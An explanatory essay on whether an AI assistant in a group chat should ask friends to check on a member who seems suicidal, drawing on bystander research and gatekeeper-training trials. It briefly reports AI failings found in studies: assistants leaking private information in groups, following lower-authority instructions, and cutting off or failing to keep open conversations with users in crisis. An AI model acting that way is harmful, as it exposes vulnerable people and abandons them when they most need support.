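# Should an AI assistant ask other group members to check on a distressed participant?

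## What an assistant can do when one member of a group seems to be in crisis

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that reply to written requests in ordinary language. Most people use them alone, but in recent years companies have also put them into group chats, where one assistant can answer several friends, relatives or colleagues as they talk to each other.

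*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes chatbots as a de facto source of mental health support for millions of people, including up to one in eight American adolescents. When someone in serious distress writes to an assistant in a one-to-one chat, the assistant can talk to them and point them towards help. In a group, it could also send a check-in request, a message asking one or more people to contact someone who seems distressed. The request might lead a friend to visit, but it might also humiliate the distressed person or go unanswered.

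Suppose six friends share a chat with an assistant, mostly to plan weekends. At 1 a.m. one of them, Maya, writes that everyone would be better off without her, then stops replying.

Maya is the distressed member of this group, the one whose messages suggest a crisis, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The other five are her peers and have no professional duty of care towards her. One of them might be a gatekeeper, a person without clinical training who has learned to notice signs of suicide risk and guide people at risk to help, but most groups of friends probably don't include one. Gatekeepers can learn these skills on a short course such as QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer).

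Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Non-suicidal self-injury means hurting oneself deliberately without intending to die. Maya has mentioned neither a plan nor an injury, and she hasn't quite written that she wants to die. But her sentence comes close to what the interpersonal theory of suicide calls perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one is a burden on others. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of the theory, this belief can lead to a desire for suicide when the person also feels that they don't belong anywhere. So the assistant has good reason to take the message seriously, but it has very little other information. The best predictors of suicide are past attempts and past self-injury, and most AI systems have no access to that history, though her friends may know it.

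Even clinicians who know a person's history can't predict suicide well. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may still be in a real crisis, but an assistant that asks for help whenever it reads a message like Maya's will mostly be asking on behalf of people who would have survived the night anyway.

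### The possible actions

The assistant has roughly seven options and could combine several of them. They differ in who sees the message and who learns something new.

| What the assistant does | Who sees the message | Who learns something new |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Maya in the group | All six friends | The five peers learn that the assistant treats her words as a possible crisis |
| Writes to Maya privately | Maya | Nobody else |
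| Asks Maya whom she would like to have with her | Maya, or all six if it asks in the group | Whoever she names; in the group, everyone also learns whom she didn't name |
| Asks the whole group to check on her | All six, including Maya | The five peers learn of the concern and that someone should act; Maya learns that the assistant has asked them |
| Asks one member privately | That member | That member; Maya and the other four don't know about the request |
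| Answers a member who asks how to help | The group or that member alone, depending on where the question came up | In the group, the others learn that this member is worried |
| Alerts someone outside the chat | The outside recipient | The recipient, who may have known nothing about Maya's state |

In this example the five peers can already read what Maya wrote, so a check-in request adds only an interpretation and a reason to act on it now. If the assistant instead drew on something Maya had confided to it in a private conversation, the same request would reveal her state of mind to people she had not chosen to tell.

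The other big difference is how much each action needs from Maya. A reply in the group, a private message and the question about whom she wants with her all depend on Maya looking at her phone, and she has gone quiet. She may be asleep or in danger, and the assistant can't tell which or go to her home to check. The main advantage of asking other people is that a friend can phone, drive over or wake a flatmate.

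Asking a single friend in private gives one person a clear task and spares Maya an audience, but the assistant has to pick that friend based only on the chat. The member who jokes with Maya most often might be the one she argued with that evening. If a friend writes at 1:10 a.m. to ask whether to call her, the assistant doesn't have to pick anyone. The friend has already noticed and decided to do something, and the assistant only helps with how. I expect few people would object to that, whatever they think about the rest of the table, though what the assistant should tell the friend still matters a great deal.

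An alert outside the chat could go to emergency services, a relative or a nominated contact, whom Maya has chosen in advance and who has agreed to be told if she seems to be in danger. Emergency services can reach her faster than a friend in another city, if anyone knows where she is. But people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that "active rescue", meaning an emergency intervention, is often fraught, especially for minority groups who face more violence from the police. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being kept in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

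### Which products put an assistant in the group

Most of these actions are only possible if the product allows them. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced the feature that most closely matched Maya's chat. It began as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025, and a week later OpenAI started opening it to logged-in users worldwide. A group could have up to twenty people. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow the conversation and judge from context when to reply and when to stay quiet, so it could have answered Maya without anyone asking it to. ChatGPT did not use personal memory in these chats, so it would not have drawn on things Maya had told it to remember elsewhere. The announcement mentions no way for ChatGPT to write privately to one member of a group.

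OpenAI is now retiring ChatGPT group chats. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group since 9 July 2026, and existing groups become read-only at varying times. OpenAI gave simplicity as the reason and wrote that it was still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) named Continua as another company working on assistants for group chats.

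OpenAI's newer offering, @ChatGPT, is for workplaces. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* introduced it on 29 September 2026 for Slack and Microsoft Teams, which companies use for internal messaging. Employees can mention it in a channel or message it directly, and everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies there. According to Slack's listing, users can also include ChatGPT when they start a group message. If Maya's five friends were colleagues, everyone in the channel, possibly including her manager, would learn from a public reply to her message that the assistant thinks she may be suicidal.

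WhatsApp promotes its assistant, Meta AI, for arranging meetings with friends and making pictures for the group chat. The Hindu reported in 2024 that Meta AI answered only questions that mentioned it by name, and that the whole group could see its answers. The Quint, in a fact-check based on WhatsApp's help pages, found that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can read only messages that mention @Meta AI or that people explicitly share with it.

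This rule about mentions matters more for Maya than anything about the assistant's judgement, because she didn't address an assistant. In WhatsApp, Meta AI would not have received her message. @ChatGPT works similarly in shared channels, since OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* instructs users to mention it when they want something and to mention it again for changes. With products like these, the first realistic chance to help comes when a friend asks the assistant what to do. OpenAI's workspace agents in Slack are an exception, because they can be set to "Respond to all relevant messages" instead of replying only to mentions. An agent on the broader setting could respond to Maya unprompted, if a message like hers counts as relevant to whatever its owner set it up to do.

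In Slack and Teams, a person can open a one-to-one chat with ChatGPT, so Maya or a worried colleague could write to it privately. To contact Maya or one of her friends first, an assistant would need permission to start private conversations with people who haven't written to it, which is separate from permission to answer direct messages.

OpenAI's announcement of group chats has one rule about vulnerable members. If anyone under 18 uses the chat, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for the whole group. OpenAI does not say there whether a supportive reply about suicide counts as sensitive content. Neither the announcement nor the entry on @ChatGPT for Slack and Teams has a rule for a member in distress. According to the Slack and Teams entry, workspace administrators control the assistant's instructions, so an employer could write its own policy.

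### What assistants do when someone writes to them alone

AI companies have a longer record of handling crises in one-to-one chats than in group chats. Saltz and Leibowicz collected what six companies had published about suicide and self-injury as of February 2026. Nearly all of them direct users to crisis services, but they differ in what else they do. Anthropic runs a classifier, a program that sorts messages, to bring up a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI combines hotline referrals with empathic replies and grounding exercises, which direct a person's attention to their surroundings. Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation if a prompt looks very likely to concern self-harm. Meta offers outside developers an optional filter, and xAI's Grok reportedly shares crisis resources inconsistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy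 on the subject from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, none of these companies referred cases of self-harm to the police or connected users directly to a human helper. OpenAI had explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it did not refer such cases to law enforcement because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. In the same post, OpenAI said it was considering whether ChatGPT might contact a designated person in severe cases if the user had opted in, an idea that later became ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. Asking friends who never agreed to such a role to check on someone would go well beyond what the companies were doing with individual users in February 2026.

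Clinicians distinguish between giving someone a phone number and a "warm handoff", in which the helper personally connects the patient with the next level of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. I don't think asking Maya's friends to check on her is equivalent to a warm handoff, because a warm handoff leads to someone with more training, and her friends have less training than a crisis counsellor and perhaps no more than the assistant.

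Independent tests have found weaknesses where Maya would need help. Santos and colleagues (2025), whose work Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, checked six language models for five behaviours that mental health professionals consider safe in a crisis. The models did many of these things, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent. That figure comes from internal tests on simulated conversations, and it measures whether the model gave the reply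 OpenAI intended, not whether a person in danger was safer afterwards. OpenAI did not publish the starting level.

### What changes when there are six people in the chat

A group is harder for an assistant than a single user, partly because developers have generally built assistants around one user, and the standard chat format has a single "user" role for everything that humans write. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when such assistants come into contact with more people. It identifies 118 cases of risk, about 80 per cent of them backed by data from the original study and the rest by argument. Workplaces account for the most cases (31), while healthcare and care settings account for only seven. The paper does not list a friends' chat with a suicidal member among its settings, so what follows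 applies its findings to Maya by analogy.

Assistants in the reviewed studies attributed one person's words to another, misjudged whom a message was for, and interrupted people who were talking among themselves. If a friend quotes Maya's sentence to ask what she meant, an assistant that confuses the speakers could ask the group to check on the wrong person. If two friends are already reassuring Maya, the assistant may do best not to interrupt.

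Privacy is also harder to protect in a group. In one of the studies, models leaked more private information in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one conversations, and anything leaked in a group reaches everyone at once. Users of shared accounts left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because they expected others to look. Maya might react the same way to a public check-in request and not mention her next bad night, though none of these studies examined requests of that kind.

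The assistant may also have to decide whose instructions to follow. Chen and colleagues call a user whose goals and instructions the assistant should represent a "principal". With one user, the choice of principal is obvious. In the group, Maya might write "please leave me alone" while a friend tells the assistant to keep trying her. Existing systems handle conflicts like this badly. Some prioritised the instruction with less authority behind it, or settled similar conflicts inconsistently. The remedies researchers have tested mostly rely on roles and permissions, which suit a company with managers and access rights. Six friends have no such hierarchy, and Maya, who has the strongest claim to decide, is the one whose judgement the others are worried about.

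Of the 118 cases, only 32 had a remedy that someone had built or tested. Another 70 had proposed remedies, and 16 had none. The closest evidence on check-in requests comes from a study of workplace assistants that contact colleagues to collect information. The study warns that too many requests from an AI take effort to answer and get in the way of colleagues' work, and Chen and colleagues list this burden among the effects that still need evaluation. Those requests were for facts a colleague already knew and could send in a short message, whereas Maya's friends would be hearing from a program at one in the morning about someone they love.

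## Whether anyone acts when a whole group is asked

If the assistant writes "Could someone check on Maya?" to the whole chat, her five friends might all want to help and still leave it to each other. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Each witness is less likely to act when others could act too.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) gives three reasons why people may not help when others could. A lone witness is the only person who can help, but when there are several, the responsibility falls on nobody in particular. They also share the blame for doing nothing. And if they can't observe each other, each can suppose that somebody else has already acted. All three reasons can apply when a message asks "someone" to check on Maya. Priya, one of the five friends, can read it, assume that Tom is already ringing Maya, and know that nobody will ask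 her in particular why she didn't.

Worsteling and Keating (2022), in *Community and bystander interventions for the prevention of suicide*, write that before bystanders help, they must notice the situation, see that it is urgent, accept that it is up to them, feel able to help and decide to do it. The assistant's message takes care of the first two steps for anyone awake to read it, but it doesn't establish who should act. Worsteling and Keating also cite a study in which one of the main reasons for not intervening in a suicide attempt was the belief that somebody closer to the person would. That belief seems especially likely among friends. For example, four of Maya's friends may each expect her best friend to respond, but the best friend went to bed at ten and may not see the message.

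### What happened in the laboratory

Darley and Latané tested the idea on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life with people they believed were other students. The other voices were recordings, and only one microphone worked at a time. One speaker, a young man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went quiet. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it, and ended the session after six minutes.

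Of the students who thought that they alone had heard the seizure, 85 per cent went for help before the man's voice cut out. The share was 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. The largest group was the same size as Maya's, with one person in trouble and five who could help. By the end of the six minutes, every student who thought they were the only listener had reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of those in the largest group had. Nobody who had not gone for help within the first three minutes did so later.

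The students who stayed showed concern. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still torn about whether to help and had not decided against it.

The victim, though, needs only one witness to help, and a larger group has more people who might. If each of *n* witnesses helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. For five witnesses at 31 per cent each, that is 84 per cent, practically the same as for a lone witness. The main drawback of the larger group was delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, but nobody in the five-witness condition had. Each of these two conditions had only 13 students, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

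### Whether danger changes this

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them as real more quickly. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other. Both findings are encouraging for Maya.

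In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those with another person in the room. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

Maya may be in more danger than that woman appeared to be, but her friends can't tell. They have only one sentence from her, followed by silence, and she might be asleep. Even in the seizure experiment, 26 of 65 students later ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening" on a list of thoughts. "Could someone check on Maya?" could be mistaken for a routine request. Mentioning the worry about suicide would probably get a faster response, but it would also tell the group more about her.

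### Requests sent as text

The best-known comparison between asking everyone and asking one person by name is Patrick Markey's 2000 study of chat rooms. *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) describes how Markey's accomplice entered 400 chat rooms over 30 days, each with between two and nineteen other people present, and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms when the question went to everyone, but the size of the room hardly mattered when the question went to one person by name.

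This is the main evidence for naming someone, but it is weak. Markey did not assign rooms at random, so busy rooms may have been slower to respond for other reasons, such as messages scrolling out of sight. The favour was trivial and the people were strangers. They were also logged in when the question arrived, whereas Priya may be asleep.

In an experiment, Blair and colleagues e-mailed 400 graduate students a message in which a supposed fellow student asked for the web address of the university library. Each recipient believed that the message had gone to them alone or to 1, 14 or 49 others as well. Among those who believed that it had gone to at most one other person, 36 per cent replied, compared with 14 per cent of those who believed that it had gone to 14 or 49 others. Increasing the number of others from 14 to 49 made no further difference.

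The table compares these results with those of the seizure experiment. The last column gives the result of Darley and Latané's formula for each row, again assuming that people decide independently.

| Study | Number of people who could help | Share of individuals who responded | Chance that at least one responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané, by the end of the seizure | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| | 2 | 62% | 86% |
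| | 5 | 31% | 84% |
| Blair and colleagues, within two weeks | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| | 2 | 33% | 55% |
| | 15 | 14% | 90% |
| | 50 | 14% | over 99% |

So a sender who needs only one answer can do better by writing to many people, even though each of them is less likely to reply. Arguing from diffusion of responsibility that a group request will go unanswered confuses each person's chance of acting with the chance that at least one person acts.

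The other e-mail studies that Blair and colleagues review mostly found similar results. In one, people who received a simple question alone replied more often and more helpfully than people who received it with four others, which again matches the number of Maya's friends. Another study, which asked people to fill in a survey, found no effect of group size. The researchers suspected that everyone assumes a survey has gone to many people and needs many answers. Maya might need only one phone call, so the library question is probably a better comparison than the survey, though answering it is still very different from helping a suicidal friend.

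The formula's assumption of independence also fails in a group chat, because the friends can read each other's replies. If Tom writes "calling her now", the others know that someone is acting, but if nobody writes, each friend may take the silence as a sign that help isn't needed. *Defending Others Online* (2023) describes this pattern, called pluralistic ignorance, among online bystanders. A 2012 thesis, *Bystander helping in response to a staged incident of cyberaggression*, tested the effect of silent bystanders in a chat room where one person was bullying another. Among its 111 participants, the odds of stepping in were about 60 per cent lower when two more people were logged in and did nothing.

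However, people who say nothing in the chat may still act. Ohio State News' *Cyberbystanders* reported another staged bullying incident, in which most students did not confront the bully but judged the bully harshly and tried to pass on that judgment afterwards. One of Maya's friends might likewise ring her without telling the group, and an assistant that sees only the group chat would conclude that nobody had acted.

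### Suicidal posts online

Research on people who read suicidal posts is sparser, and most of it is about strangers. Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman (2015), in *Case study of posts before and after a suicide*, analysed what happened when a 21-year-old man announced on a Swedish forum in 2010 that he would kill himself. In the little over an hour before he died, other users wrote 21 posts. Seven encouraged him, two doubted that he meant it, and another seven, from three users, tried to talk him out of it. Some users traced his internet connection and called the emergency services, who arrived too late. Of 95 later posts about prevention, 62 per cent implied that contact with him could have stopped him, and one user regretted not calling at the start.

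The forum was anonymous and known for provocation, so the cruelty there is weak evidence of how Maya's friends would behave. They are more likely to respond with disbelief and delay, as forum users also did. A friend who has heard Maya talk like this before may be slower to worry than a stranger.

More recent work is about what people intend to do. *Mobilizing the bystanders* (2026) cites a finding that people are more willing to report posts about self-harm when they feel others expect them to. A check-in request might create that expectation, although reporting a post to a platform is a much smaller step than ringing a friend. In *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?* (2021), 189 young people rated their intention to intervene online before and after the #chatsafe campaign, and the median score rose from 84 to 88. Neither finding shows how often people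 in a private group chat contact a friend who has written something like Maya's message.

### The assistant's reply may look like help

When an assistant answers Maya first, with sympathy and a crisis line number, her friends may feel that she is already being helped. The evidence for this is indirect. Blair and colleagues suggest that people who open a group request late may assume someone has already dealt with it, and they cite research in which people who reached the scene of an accident late felt less responsible than those who came early. A friend who opens the chat at 1:20 and finds a long, competent reply from the assistant is in a similar position.

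But there is also some evidence against it. In one version of the seizure experiment, five students believed that the other listener was an undergraduate preparing for medical school who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five still reported the seizure, but such a small group rules out very little. Blair and colleagues also cite work by Leonard Bickman, who found that bystanders who were in no position to help did not hold other people back. An assistant that can't phone Maya or go to her flat is that kind of bystander, provided her friends realise it. So it would make sense for the assistant to write plainly that it has not reached her or contacted anyone else. No experiment described here tested this with an AI system.

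### Too many people may respond

The opposite problem is that all five friends write to Maya within a few minutes. For *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt*, Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues (2026) interviewed people whom others had interrupted during a suicide attempt in a public place. Several wanted gentle help that didn't draw attention. One said that "the fewer people you can have involved, the better", because six, seven or twenty people watching and asking questions could be overwhelming in itself. Another was angry when a friend phoned by chance during his attempt, but after they talked he credited the call with stopping him.

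This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the worry about the assistant's reply, because it comes from people who had been suicidal. But they were describing crowds, police officers and passers-by, and a few were only saying what they themselves would prefer. Five text messages may feel different. Maya can leave them unread, and she might take them as proof that her friends don't think they'd be better off without her. She might also find them mortifying if they arrive because an assistant raised the alarm in front of everyone.

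### Choosing whom to ask

It is reasonable, then, to address one person even if someone would respond to a group request. A named request should get a quicker start, let one friend know that it's up to her, and spare Maya from hearing from everyone at once. But once the assistant has named Priya, the other four may treat it as her job, and then nobody will ring Maya if Priya is asleep. Markey's study doesn't show what the people he didn't name would have done.

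Naming two people might reduce that risk. In Blair and colleagues' study, people replied almost as often when an e-mail also went to one other person as when it went to them alone. But in the seizure experiment, the share of people who responded fell from 85 to 62 per cent when there was one other listener, so the evidence on pairs is mixed. A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to ask one friend to post a short note in the chat once she has reached Maya, and to ask another if no answer comes within a few minutes. No one knows exactly how long it should wait. An assistant that speaks only when somebody mentions it can't follow up this way.

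At 1 a.m., the most important factor in choosing whom to ask first is who is awake, and a friend who wrote at 12:55 is more likely to be awake than one who last wrote at nine. The assistant can't see who is reading without replying, and even read receipts may not help much. Blair and colleagues found them highly unreliable in their pilot work on e-mail.

Closeness is a sensible next criterion. According to PsyPost's *New study explores bystander intervention in cyberbullying*, how close bystanders felt to the victim was the factor most consistently tied to whether they would intervene. But an assistant can judge closeness only by who answers whom in the chat, and Maya's closest friend may rarely write there because the two of them talk on the phone every day. The chat also may not mention who lives ten minutes from her or who has a key to her home.

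Past conflict is the hardest thing to see and can do the most damage. Cliffe and colleagues interviewed a woman who said an ex-boyfriend had dragged her away so roughly that she was covered in bruises. He had been close to her, and an assistant that chose whom to ask by counting messages might have chosen him first.

The people in the chat know most of these things, so the assistant could let them correct its guess by asking, "Priya, could you ring Maya now, or pass this to someone who'd be better?" Priya would know that she is expected to act, and she could pass the request on without explaining that she and Maya aren't speaking, or that she can't cope with such a call tonight. Nobody has tested that wording, and it relies on Priya to judge who would be better when she may not know whom Maya would want.

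## What gatekeeper training teaches and what the trials found

Suppose Priya rings Maya and gets through. She has to decide whether to mention suicide, what to say if Maya says she has been thinking about it, and when to bring in somebody else. Gatekeeper courses prepare people for this kind of conversation. In *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2024) compare them to CPR courses, which also try to teach basic skills to as many people as possible without making them experts.

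A course would help Maya if it changed what Priya does on the phone and if that change made Maya safer. Researchers have mostly not measured either effect. The *Suicide prevention research bulletin* from Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, reports that most studies look at the gatekeepers themselves, and that less is known about referrals, help-seeking or suicide rates among the people around them.

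### Question, persuade, refer

*The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program* (Chakouch, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how QPR teaches people to recognise warning signs and then ask the person about suicidal thoughts and feelings. In Maya's case, the signs are her saying that everyone would be better off without her and the silence that followed. If Priya had this training, she would ask Maya directly whether she is thinking about suicide. "Are you all right?" is easier to say, but Maya can answer that she's just tired and end the call.

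Many people find it hard to ask someone directly about suicide. The Dutch foundation 113 Zelfmoordpreventie runs a free online course called Just-Ask, which follows QPR's three steps and takes about an hour. Von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues studied its trainees in *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (2026). One trainee wrote that they now dared to use concrete words, got less nervous and were less afraid of doing it "wrong".

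In the "persuade" step, Priya tries to have a supportive, reassuring conversation in which Maya may become willing to accept help. Priya will probably spend most of it listening, and she doesn't have to convince Maya that life is worth living.

"Refer" means getting the person to clinical support, because a gatekeeper doesn't provide treatment. The last lesson of Just-Ask covers how to involve other people, reach professional help and deal with long waiting lists. At one in the morning Priya can't book an appointment for Maya, but she can ring a crisis line with her and stay on the call until a counsellor answers. That would be much closer to a warm handoff than posting a phone number in the group chat.

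The three steps help only once Priya and Maya are talking. If Maya doesn't pick up, Priya still has to decide whether to drive over, wake a flatmate or call the emergency services, and neither the question nor the persuasion helps her decide.

### An hour of teaching, sometimes with practice

*QPR Gatekeeper Training*, a review by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), puts the course at about one hour, online or in person. Chakouch and colleagues give 60 to 90 minutes for the online version. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours*, a 2018 review by Mo, Ko and Xin, found that QPR in schools usually took a single session of one to three hours.

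One American trial used a one-hour version with a lecture, a ten-minute video, booklets, referral cards and time for questions. Trainees could complete it without ever asking another person about suicide aloud, so the researchers added 25 minutes of role-play for half of them.

The eight-session Chinese course that Chen, Qu and colleagues tested puts more emphasis on practice. Teachers first watch the trainers act out a conversation, then work in groups of three. One plays the gatekeeper, one plays a pupil at risk and one observes. They swap roles until everyone has tried each part and received feedback.

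This kind of practice seems sensible, and Orygen's bulletin cites studies in which school staff handled filmed role-plays better after training. But the pooled trials provide weaker evidence that such skills improve reliably.

### Knowledge and confidence

*Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials published between 2000 and 2024. The trials used different questionnaires, so the researchers converted the results into standardised mean differences. A standardised mean difference is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

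Immediately after training, the difference was 0.72 for knowledge about suicide, 0.73 for self-efficacy (people's confidence that they could help) and 0.69 for how prepared people felt. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.72 puts the average trained person above roughly three quarters of untrained people. The estimate for skill was 0.62, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.47 to 1.70, so the data are also consistent with no improvement or even a decline.

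Much of the knowledge fades: the difference was 0.64 one to five months after training and 0.25 after more than five months. Confidence held up better, at 0.86 and 0.69 over the same periods. Each figure draws on different trials, so they don't follow one group of people over time. But they suggest that half a year after a course, Priya might feel almost as capable as she did on the day and remember considerably less of what she learned.

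The figures may also be too high, because small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Liu and colleagues used trim and fill, a method that estimates the average with the missing studies included. The difference in knowledge fell from 0.72 to 0.13 and the difference in confidence from 0.73 to 0.44, and neither adjusted figure was clearly above zero. Trim and fill is a rough method when results vary as much as these do, and a separate test found no significant sign of publication bias, but the 0.72 figure remains uncertain.

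Chakouch and colleagues randomly assigned 524 Australian adults to QPR online or to Recognise and Respond, a new course with Australian case studies and local referral options. On a confidence scale from 6 to 30, the QPR group's score rose from 20.7 to 25.1 after training and was 25.8 three months later. The Recognise and Respond group's score rose from 20.2 to 24.6 after training and was 24.9 three months later.

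The researchers concluded that the new course was no worse than QPR. They had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to five points, which was generous, since neither group had gained that much by the end of training. But the gap was under one point at both later surveys, so the conclusion doesn't depend on where they set the limit. A bigger weakness is that everyone in the trial received training, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the courses. Also, 69 per cent of participants did not complete the three-month survey.

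The same trial also tested judgement by asking participants to read remarks by a suicidal person and rate how suitable different replies were. The QPR group's average score rose from 7.8 to 8.1 out of 10. That is a gain of about a fifth of a baseline standard deviation, while their confidence rose by more than a whole one. Many of them could already tell a good reply from a bad one, so they had less room to improve. Even so, how confident Maya's friends sound may be a poor guide to which of them would respond well.

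The Dutch study is relevant here because some of its trainees were friends of young people with suicidal thoughts. Of its 9,182 participants, 1,142 were informal gatekeepers, including 659 relatives and 288 friends. The friends rated their own knowledge at 11.0 before the course and 16.4 after it, on a scale from 4 to 20. Their confidence rose from 11.3 to 15.3 on a similar scale. This study had no untrained group either. About 40 per cent of the informal gatekeepers had dropped out by the survey straight after the course, compared with 15 per cent of the professionals, so the averages may leave out friends who found the course useless or upsetting.

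### Intention

A person can know how to step in and feel able to do it, but still not intend to. *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention* (Spafford, McWhirter Boisen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest review of intention, covering 43 studies with 21,720 adult participants. Their intention to step in rose by 1.03 standard deviations just after training, a very large gain, and was still 0.78 standard deviations above its pre-training level at the next follow-up.

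These numbers compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of an untrained group, so the gain includes the effect of anything else that changed their answers in the meantime. After an hour about preventing suicide, people can also easily tell which answer is expected, and they can say yes without having to act on it yet.

The Chinese trial does have an untrained group. Chen, Qu and colleagues randomly assigned 84 schools in the city of Yunfu, with 4,140 class teachers, to receive the course or to wait for it. Just after training, the trained teachers' willingness to step in was 0.78 standard deviations higher than the untrained teachers'. The difference was 0.40 after six months and 0.39 after a year. The trained teachers' lead in knowledge and sense of competence also shrank by about half over the year. So much of the effect disappears within months, but the rest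 seems fairly stable.

### What people do afterwards

Spafford and colleagues found much smaller gains for actual behaviour, such as asking someone about suicide or referring them to help, with 0.33 at the first follow-up and 0.22 in the longer term. Liu and colleagues, who included only randomised trials, found an overall difference of 0.16, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.37, which is compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

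In the table of results, the figures from Spafford and colleagues are changes within the same people, and the rest are differences between trained and untrained people.

| Outcome | Review or trial | Just after training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Liu and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.64 at 1–5 months, 0.25 after more than 5 months |
| Confidence | Liu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.86 at 1–5 months, 0.69 after more than 5 months |
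| Intention | Spafford and colleagues | 1.03 | 0.78 at short-term follow-up |
| Willingness to step in | Chen, Qu and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.40 at 6 months, 0.39 at 12 months |
| Helping behaviour | Spafford and colleagues | – | 0.33 at short-term and 0.22 at long-term follow-up |
| Helping behaviour | Liu and colleagues | – | 0.07 at 1–5 months, 0.15 after more than 5 months |

Spafford and colleagues warn that the studies behind their figures are of low quality. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Spafford (2023) found no sign that the place where people trained made a difference. She couldn't compare online with face-to-face courses because too few studies covered online ones.

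Lack of opportunity may explain part of the gap between intention and behaviour. Someone can complete a course, sincerely intend to help and then not meet a suicidal person for a year. That person would give the same answers on a questionnaire about behaviour as someone who saw the signs and did nothing. A check-in request would give Priya the opportunity to help, since it tells her who may be in danger and that she should act now. Her training might have more effect in that situation than the trials found on average, but they did not test this.

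The Chinese trial has the most encouraging result on behaviour. Over twelve months, teachers in the trained schools identified 2,096 pupils as at risk of suicide, compared with 1,335 in the other schools. Teachers in the trained schools talked to 37 per cent of the pupils they identified, and to parents or other carers in 37 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for both in the untrained schools. They referred 20 per cent of the pupils to professional help, against 12 per cent in the untrained schools.

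Three weaknesses limit this evidence. The teachers reported their own behaviour and knew whether they had taken the course. The researchers assigned whole schools to training but compared behaviour as if each teacher were independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Nobody checked whether the additional pupils were at risk, so some may have been false alarms. The trained teachers also reported that they did not talk to most of the pupils they had identified.

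A class teacher in China also has more reason to act than a friend does. These teachers see the same pupils every day and are responsible for monitoring their mental health. In Guangdong, the province that includes Yunfu, a school that finds an obvious suicide risk must keep the pupil under supervision and tell the family promptly. Priya doesn't have a teacher's duties or a school to support her.

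### When training doesn't change behaviour

Several other studies found little or no change in what people did. The best known is a trial of QPR by the psychologist Peter Wyman and his colleagues in 32 American schools with 55,000 pupils. Half the schools received the training first and the others later, according to Wyman's slides on the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's website (SPRC (2023)). The researchers followed 342 members of staff, 60 per cent of them teachers.

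A year later, the trained staff knew more and felt more able to help. The training had a smaller effect on how many pupils they asked about suicide, and that effect came mainly from staff who had already been asking before the course. Most of the others didn't start asking regularly after an hour or so of teaching and a refresher.

This is what one would expect in Maya's group. If Tom already talks at length with Maya about how she's doing, a course might help him ask the hard question. If he has only ever sent her jokes, the course might inform him without making him any more likely to call her.

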